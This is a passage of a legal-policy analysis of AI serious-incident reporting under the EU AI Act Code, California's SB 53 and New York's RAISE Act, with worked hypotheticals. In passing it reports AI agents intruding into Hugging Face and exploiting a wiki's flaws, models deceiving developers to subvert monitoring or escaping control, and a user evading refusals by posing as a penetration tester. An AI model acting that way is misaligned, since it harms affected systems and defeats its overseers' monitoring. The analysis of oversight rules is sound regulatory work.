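The developer in the example could identify its model's part only because it still had the conversations. Recital (j) of the Code explains that developers can't track and document incidents "only in retrospect", because the relevant information is often scattered and the developer may have lost or overwritten some of it by the time it learns of an incident. This is the Code's reason for processes that keep track of information before an incident happens.

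However, neither the recital nor Measure 3.5 sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The five-year rule covers relevant information that a developer has gathered under Commitment 9, and that information needn't include every conversation.

Recital (j) also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make developers less reluctant to report. Act legal compares this principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which reporting doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. That caution seems justified, because the developer has to explain how its safeguards failed and the recital doesn't stop the AI Office from relying on that explanation in an investigation.

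### Near misses

Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. Near misses can still trigger Model Report updates and framework reviews, and developers must consider them, including those involving similar models, when identifying a model's systemic risks.

A developer may also have to tell the AI Office about a near miss when it reports a later incident. The patterns it must disclose include individual or aggregate data on near misses connected to the incident. Suppose that in January 2027 three other accounts had tried the same trick against other water companies and failed. The developer would have had no duty to file an incident report about those attempts at the time. But it would have to include them in its July report if it had detected the pattern and could reasonably connect it to the February attack.

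### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act requires companies that offer high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. They report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office. If a recruitment tool built on a frontier model excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, the tool's maker may have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

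Under Article 73, a company generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement affecting people across several member states. Cybersecurity breaches have no separate deadline.

Article 73 is stricter than the Code about what happens after an incident. Before informing the authorities, a company may not alter its system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no such restriction, so a model developer can change its safeguards before it reports. Doing so makes sense when other users may be copying the attack, but it could make it harder to reconstruct what the model did. Article 73 also gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a notification, while Commitment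 9 sets no deadline for the AI Office.

The duty was set to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Companies will therefore probably have little to report under Article 73 before those dates.

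The Commission released its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version. The draft interprets some harms narrowly. For example, a breach of fundamental rights obligations is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale.

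### Whether developers can tell what to report

Lawyers and scholars have long criticised the criteria for a serious incident. While the Act was still before the legislature, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised the problem of how to judge consistently when an incident becomes serious. DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, and that industry had broadly criticised the resulting confusion.

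*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible because the definition of a serious incident depends on the harm that follows, so an equally alarming failure could fall outside it if nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks.

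The Commission has responded mainly with draft guidance. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says the guidance should let companies "clearly determine" whether they have to report. But the guidance covers only high-risk systems. Frontier developers can use its reasoning, as in the water company example, though they don't know whether the AI Office will accept it.

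On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template helps developers that have decided to report an incident, but it does not help them decide whether they must.

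Act legal also criticised the form, saying one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft form for Article 73, has such a field. It also has fields for when the company detected the incident and when it realised that the incident was reportable. Measure 9.2 of the Code doesn't require the date the developer became aware of its model's involvement, even though all four deadlines run from that date. The AI Office may have to ask for the date to tell whether a report was late.

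Developers have begun to report incidents despite the uncertainty. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about AI agents that used a German wiki as a message board, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. Four researchers had attributed 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

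None of the harms in Article 3(49) is obvious in this case. OpenAI may have treated it as a cybersecurity breach or reported it out of caution. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Act requires such notifications to be accurate and faithful about the measures they propose. He declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadlines.

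## California's SB 53: incident reports and published frameworks

California sets a far higher threshold for reporting an incident than the EU does. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only a few state AI bills address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and SB 53 was the first of these to become law. In keeping with that focus, the Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Misuse by a user nearly always counts as one only if it has already caused a catastrophe.

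### What counts as a catastrophic risk

If misuse is reportable at all, it is usually because it falls under the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon, escape control or act without meaningful human oversight. Unsupervised conduct counts if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, according to the enacted text reproduced by AGORA.

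The words "single incident" may exclude a lot of misuse. Suppose a gang's AI agents, running unattended, rob 1,000 companies of $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but the developer could treat each robbery as a separate incident. The Act doesn't define "incident", so the state could argue that the whole campaign is one incident. Stolen software may count towards the $1 billion because property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

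The Act makes three exceptions. A risk isn't catastrophic if it comes from:

- information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model;
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- a model combined with other software, when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The exception for public information could determine whether a developer files a report after a weapons attack. For example, a model might have gathered steps scattered across thirty chemistry papers and arranged them into a working procedure. Every fact was public, but perhaps not in a "substantially similar form". The developer makes this comparison first, and if it concludes that the exception applies, it won't file the report that would let the state check its reasoning.

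### Which incidents can involve a user

The four kinds of critical safety incident differ in how much harm must have happened and in whether a user's misuse can qualify:

| Kind of incident | Harm that must have happened | Can a user's misuse qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification or theft of them | Death or bodily injury | Only if the person stole or tampered with the weights |
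| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, for weapons and for attacks that a user leaves a model to carry out alone |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Only if the model also escapes someone's control |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardly ever, because the model has to do the deceiving |

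Under these rules, a developer may have to report a death if someone steals a model's weights and uses them to work out how to poison one person, but not if the poisoner gets the same help through a paid account. The Act's separate whistleblower chapter has its own definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

The cyberattack part of the definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A $3 billion attack therefore falls outside it if a criminal directs the model step by step, but may fall within it if the criminal starts the attack and leaves the model to run unattended. Oddly, this makes the developer less likely to have to report an attack the more closely the criminal supervises the model. The Act doesn't explain what makes oversight "meaningful", so it is hard to classify an attack in which the criminal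 checks on the model once a day.

The table entry is "probably" because the Act covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read two ways. Suppose a user makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and releases it in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 30. On the stricter reading, the risk didn't materialise, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties and there were 42. On the broader reading, the foreseeable risk was a mass-casualty attack, which did take place, and the 42 casualties are harm resulting from it.

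The stricter reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. But the Act instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings include the need to inform authorities promptly of emerging risks. A cautious developer would report the attack. Neither reading covers a user whom the police arrest before he releases the nerve agent.

Only deception by a model is reportable before anyone suffers harm, and the definition is narrow. A user who gets past a model's refusals by posing as a penetration tester has deceived the model and the developer, but this isn't reportable before harm occurs because the model itself hasn't deceived anyone.

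### When the deadlines start and who receives the report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency management agency, within 15 days of discovering it. An earlier version of the bill would have sent the reports to the Attorney General, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

If the developer finds that such an incident puts somebody at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but it is unclear from the Act whether an urgent disclosure to the police replaces the later report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would make both.

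National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the 24-hour deadline as applying to incidents that involve death or serious injury. The statute is narrower, because it requires an imminent risk of further death or serious injury. A developer would have 15 days to report a poison gas attack that had killed 60 people if the only attacker were in custody, but 24 hours if he had escaped with a second canister.

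The 24-hour rule rarely works as a duty to warn about misuse, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and misuse generally counts as one only after harm has occurred. If a developer reads a conversation on Monday in which a user plans to release a nerve agent on Wednesday, SB 53 therefore does not require it to call the police, though most developers presumably would.

The Act also leaves "discovering" undefined. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a note for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to define the word themselves because the deadlines run from discovery.

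The choice of definition can change the deadline by weeks. Suppose a nerve agent attack on 1 March 2027 kills or seriously injures 70 people, and police arrest the attacker the same day. On 10 March an employee of the developer finds the conversations in which the model helped him. The company's lawyers then compare the model's answers with published chemistry, and on 24 March they conclude that the exception for public information doesn't apply. The report is due on 25 March if the developer discovered the incident when the employee found the conversations, but not until 8 April if it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached their conclusion. Under the EU Code, a developer aware of its model's involvement on 10 March would have had to report the deaths by 20 March.

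The Act gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, so a developer that learns of an attack six months later still has 15 days. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill had described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The Act does not refer to what a developer should have known, so an unread warning in a reviewer's queue may not start the deadline.

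After the first report, the developer "may" file an amended one if it learns more. The EU Code, by contrast, requires further reports until the incident is resolved, then a final one.

### No express duty to watch users

SB 53 does not require developers to monitor how people use their models. Its operative provisions mention monitoring only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". This wording implies that developers monitor their models.

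SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must list any general restrictions on how people may use the model and give the public a way to contact the developer. But the Act doesn't require the developer to check whether users follow the restrictions, or to investigate what people tell it.

The Act has no rule on keeping conversations or account records either. Its only retention period for developers is five years, for information they remove from the documents they publish.

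A developer that never examines its traffic can therefore comply with the reporting duty by reporting nothing, as long as nobody brings an incident to its attention. A developer that scans conversations will find more incidents and have more to report, so the reporting duty on its own gives developers a modest reason to monitor less.

### How a published promise becomes binding

Large frontier developers must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has to describe their approach to ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", applying safeguards, using outside assessors and managing the risks of their own use of their models.

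The Act doesn't prescribe what a developer must do about any of these subjects. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't.

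Suppose a developer's framework promises that software will scan every conversation on its chatbot for signs of biological weapons work, and that a trained reviewer will read each flagged conversation within a day. The next year the developer halves its team of reviewers, and flagged conversations start to wait three weeks. The developer has broken California law by failing to comply with its own framework, even though the delay has caused no harm and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets a deadline for such a review.

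The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. If the company in the example kept telling the public that reviewers read everything within a day, that would probably be a separate violation. The Act makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule that a developer must follow its framework has no such exception, so an honest mistake about staffing would not excuse the delays.

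The first weakness of this route to a monitoring duty is that the developer controls the wording. A developer that wrote only that it "maintains appropriate processes to identify incidents" would have promised almost nothing, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. Developers that make precise commitments therefore take on more legal risk than those that stay vague, which is a poor incentive if the state wants to know what monitoring takes place.

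Even fairly specific wording in a framework can lead to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model that had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it. The dispute was about safeguards against the model's own behavior, but a developer could answer a complaint about monitoring users in the same way.

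The developer can also amend its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. The company in the example could have replaced "within a day" with "promptly" before it cut the team. The public might then have been reading the old version for up to 30 days, and it isn't clear which version would have bound the company until the new one was published. Publication still restrains developers somewhat, because journalists and researchers can compare versions and ask why a commitment was removed.

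Outsiders may not see every commitment, because a developer can redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A developer might well redact details of its monitoring, because a list of what a classifier detects would help people evade it.

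Finally, the framework covers only catastrophic risks, so a promise to look for people planning nerve agent attacks belongs in it. A promise to look for romance scams probably falls outside it, and SB 53 may not make that promise enforceable even if the developer publishes both on the same page.

Older laws may apply to some of these other promises. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how well it monitored its models. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.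 The allegations concern models in testing, but a company that exaggerated how closely it monitored its customers could face a similar claim.

### What Cal OES receives

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal, which it presents on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal came some time after the duties began. When Mondaq's note appeared, the office had published contact details for reports but had not yet released an official system.

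The portal accepts critical safety incident reports from developers and the public. Victims of misuse can therefore report directly to the authorities in California, whereas the AI Office's tools offer no such route in the EU. But it is hard for victims to know what to report, because someone whose company has lost its data in a cyberattack will seldom know whether an AI model was used, let alone which one.

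Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Internal use includes having a model write the company's code or run its experiments. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives regular reports on risks from a model's use by the developer's own staff, who may number a few thousand, but not on risks from its use by many millions of customers. The office is told about customer use only when there is a critical safety incident. The transparency report covers risks to the public, but the developer publishes it at or before release, when it can't yet know what users will do.

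The legislature exempted the incident reports and the summaries from California's public records law because it believed the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Neither office has a duty to warn other developers, even if the same attack would work on their models.

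The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual report that Cal OES must produce for the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. The report will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies fall under the Act, especially if the press has already covered an incident. The office may therefore publish little more than a count. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incident met the definition or that developers discovered none.

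SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Because the federal standard need not require any report to California, Cal OES may one day receive fewer reports, and the state could lose direct information about incidents. In September 2026 no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

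### Deciding which reports matter

Cal OES has to decide which of the reports it receives need attention first. Singer and colleagues count this triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, so their work may well influence how the office triages reports. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, which has to follow the rules their report discusses.

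The Act requires the office to review developers' reports and allows it to review reports from the public, but sets no deadline for reviews and no criteria for urgency. Suppose that in one week the portal receives a developer's report about a deceptive model and forty messages from the public, most of them from people who believe a chatbot has harmed them. One of the forty might come from a hospital technician who has watched an AI agent lock up patient records. The office would have to read the developer's report but could lawfully leave the technician's message unread.

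Under the statute, the reporting mechanism must "include" four basic items, which suggests the list is a minimum. Cal OES could probably add questions that would make triage easier, such as which model was involved, whether a person directed it and whether the same method still works. The Act doesn't state whether a developer would have to answer them.

Sorting reports well won't help much if few arrive. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks for later policy. Its incident reports do this badly for misuse, because the state mostly receives evidence after more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured. Developers don't have to report failed attempts, even though these would show much earlier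 which safeguards users can get past. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Proposals to widen the duty

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has accepted that the reporting duty is too narrow. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), one aim was to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent intrusions by AI agents.

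The governor published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. His expert panel proposed expanding incident reporting and cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The panel also wants the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If those standards covered monitoring, a developer could no longer drop that duty by rewriting its framework.

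None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to enact "full incident reporting". The effect on misuse would depend on the drafting. A definition that added only loss of control would cover agents that break out of a test, but not a user who plans an attack through an ordinary account and is caught before carrying it out. A 48-hour deadline would bring reports in sooner, though it too would presumably start only when the developer discovers an incident.

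## New York's RAISE Act: a shorter deadline and a narrower trigger

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred or when it learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did, which usually happens earlier. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and Bloomberg Government describe only the first trigger, which can make the trigger look narrower than it is. The law's final version has a narrower list of events that developers must report than its first version did.

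### Two texts with the same name

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original text and replaces it with a new one. Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026).

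Many summaries still describe the first text. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) is explicitly based on the version signed in December. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* is meant to describe the final version but includes cost thresholds that the amendment removed. The quickest way to tell the two versions apart is by their terms. The first text uses "safety incidents" and "critical harm", and the amended one uses "critical safety incidents" and "catastrophic risk".

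| | First text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Every frontier developer |
| Threshold for the gravest harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Reportable before any harm | Listed kinds of incident that showed an increased risk of critical harm | Only a model's deception of its developer |
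| Start of the 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in one | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts supporting a reasonable belief in one |
| Who receives the report | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

### Misuse that has not yet done harm

The first version of the act would have required developers to report known cases of critical harm and some events that came before any harm. Those earlier events had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). They also had to be one of several listed kinds, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

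Suppose a user gets past a model's refusals and obtains working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but the police arrest him before he has bought any equipment. The instructions are good evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. The original text would have required the developer to report the event within 72 hours if it was one of the listed kinds, but the amended text doesn't, because nobody has been hurt.

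The amended text uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's SB 53. It covers fewer early warnings than the first text did. Almost the only one it covers is a model deceiving its developer, which doesn't include people misusing a model.

In other respects the amendment widened the duty. An attack that seriously injures 70 people can now count as a catastrophe, whereas under the first text it could have been reportable only as evidence of increased risk. The duty now also covers frontier developers with modest revenue, although the civil penalties clause names only large developers.

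### What else the amendment removed

The original version of the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended law has no such ban.

It also lacks the first text's detailed rules on testing. According to Mondaq's summary, those rules required a developer's safety protocol to explain how the developer tested whether people could misuse a model, modify it, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. These duties applied before release, so they wouldn't have required developers to monitor users. But working out how people might misuse a model would have given its developer a better idea of what to watch for.

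The amended law also no longer covers most distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train using a large model or its outputs to achieve similar abilities. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the first text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no separate rule for them, so it probably covers a distilled model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. Distilled models are usually cheaper to run than the large models they imitate, which makes them attractive to both ordinary customers and criminals.

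### When the 72 hours start

Hochul had wanted a 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, and a requirement to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders won back both the shorter deadline and the requirement to report when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The second of these may matter more than the first. A company controls when it makes a determination and could delay it by scheduling another meeting. It has less control over when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", and the 72 hours start then even if nobody at the company has drawn the conclusion.

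Suppose that on Wednesday 5 May 2027 a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a computer chip factory and leaves it running overnight. The agent rewrites the control software and wrecks the machines. On Friday 7 May a security firm sends the developer logs showing that its model carried out the attack with nobody supervising. The factory's owner estimates the damage at $600 million, which is below the threshold.

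At 2 p.m. on Monday 10 May, the owner raises the figure to $1.4 billion and tells the developer. The developer's incident committee meets on Monday 17 May and determines at 10 a.m. that a critical safety incident has occurred.

If the 72 hours run from the facts, the report is due by 2 p.m. on Thursday 13 May. If they run from the determination, it is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday 20 May. California's deadline would be 25 May or 1 June, depending on which event counts as "discovering" the incident.

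New York's law doesn't specify which deadline applies when the two differ. The developer could argue that the word "or" lets it choose, since the legislature could have added "whichever is earlier" and didn't. But a developer nearly always learns the facts before it makes a determination, so if it could choose the later deadline, the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect. The legislature also described timely reporting as essential in its findings, and the bill's sponsor announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The developer would therefore be unwise to wait until 20 May.

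The facts must support a belief that every part of the definition is met, including the size of the loss. On 7 May the developer knew what its model had done, but the damage figure it had was well under $1 billion. If the factory's engineers had warned that day that the figure would probably double, the 72-hour period might have started then.

Both triggers still depend on what the developer knows. If a classifier flags a conversation and no reviewer opens it, the developer probably hasn't learned anything from the flag. The law also doesn't settle whose knowledge counts, for instance if a contractor reads the conversation on a Saturday and tells the company on Tuesday.

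New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent risks of death or serious injury. This urgent warning doesn't replace the ordinary report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

### Models that others have modified

The amended law has no clause on incidents involving a model that someone other than the developer has altered. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and it isn't clear whether a downloaded copy still counts as the developer's model after someone else has trained the refusals out of it.

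There is a fair argument that a modified copy is still the same model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment, so the legislature had modification in mind when it described what developers do. But a company could argue that enough retraining makes the copy a different model, and the law does not define how much is enough.

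The person who altered the model will rarely have a duty to report, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to qualify as a frontier developer. That leaves only the original developer to report, and it can't see what happens on other people's machines. If it does learn of an incident, the law lets it argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which may help it in a lawsuit but doesn't exempt it from reporting.

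### The new office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the law. On 21 September, Governor Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office was to hire more staff.

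Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened on 10 November. They file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew it at least every two years. Registration doesn't concern monitoring, but DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will no longer have to estimate how many large developers the law covers. These companies also fund DIGIT through fees, each paying a proportionate share.

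DIGIT, like Cal OES, receives incident reports from developers and the public, along with summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to submit the summaries on a different schedule, whereas Cal OES doesn't have to agree. The department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

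New York also closed a gap in California's arrangements for federal rules. Developers that follow a federal reporting standard instead of New York's must send DIGIT copies of their federal reports when they file them.

### Could its rules require monitoring?

DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the law. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

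This power would probably let DIGIT make developers disclose how they monitor. A rule might require each company to report every quarter what share of conversations its classifiers scan, even if that share is zero, how many flagged conversations its staff read, and how many accounts it banned for weapons work.

A rule ordering the company to start scanning would be much harder to defend, because scanning is neither reporting nor publication and the law contains no monitoring duty for a rule to implement. DIGIT's best argument would rely on the safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. But that clause doesn't require the developer to use any particular method.

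It is harder to say whether DIGIT could require developers to report near misses. DIGIT could present such a duty as an additional reporting requirement, and the law's list of examples is expressly not exhaustive. Developers would reply that the legislature removed such a duty from the first text, so an office can't restore it by rule.

DIGIT may achieve more through the frameworks. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which the sponsor lists as one way the law goes further than California's. A promise of "appropriate processes" would probably not meet that standard, and a more specific promise would bind the developer. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so someone outside the company should notice if a framework is vague about monitoring.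 However, a developer could still rely on tips if it described that system in detail.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any rules by the end of November 2026, and legislators may act first. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit companies' computing power.

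### The Citizens and Technology Lab's memo

In October the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on the law's reporting system, responding to the law itself rather than to a consultation by DIGIT. Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise the memo's argument in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They seem to describe an earlier version of the law, since they mention cost thresholds and regular audits that the amended law doesn't contain. Their main criticisms still apply to the amended law.

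They argue that a threshold based on training compute can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, what tools they have and where people use them. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer would have no traffic to examine, and New York's law wouldn't apply to a model below the threshold.

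Matias and Zhang propose extending incident reporting to the whole supply chain, which would presumably include the companies that host models or build agents on them. Those companies can see activity that the developer can't. The change would also cover many more firms, some of them small, and Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. Without standards, DIGIT could receive many reports that it can't compare.

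They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. Easier filing would help when a company knows of an incident but is reluctant to do the paperwork, though it would do little to make companies look for incidents.

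## What developers' own safety frameworks promise

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely let them decide what it promises about misuse after release. The wording of these frameworks therefore determines how much monitoring the states can enforce. Developers were writing them before any law required it. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies' policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

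### One company, two documents

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The latest version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. In December 2025, Anthropic released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". It was the first major developer to detail a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

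OpenAI has made the same split. Its voluntary document is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU Code framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

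California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a company breaks the framework it published under SB 53, but probably not when it breaks only its voluntary policy. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard it had promised to maintain in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, it would break its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, only if that document contained the same promise. Anthropic could still violate the Act by telling the public that the safeguard hadn't been weakened, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to what a framework contains.

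OpenAI's two documents are harder to separate. The Frontier Governance Framework states that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. The state could therefore argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it referred readers to the appendix without promising to follow it.

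There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from a legal one. A company that risks a penalty for every sentence will write cautiously, so its voluntary policy can contain goals that its lawyers would remove from the legal one. Anthropic also wants to limit its voluntary policy to the measures it considers most important and deal with other legal obligations elsewhere. However, readers may wrongly assume that a regulator can enforce an ambitious promise in the voluntary policy.

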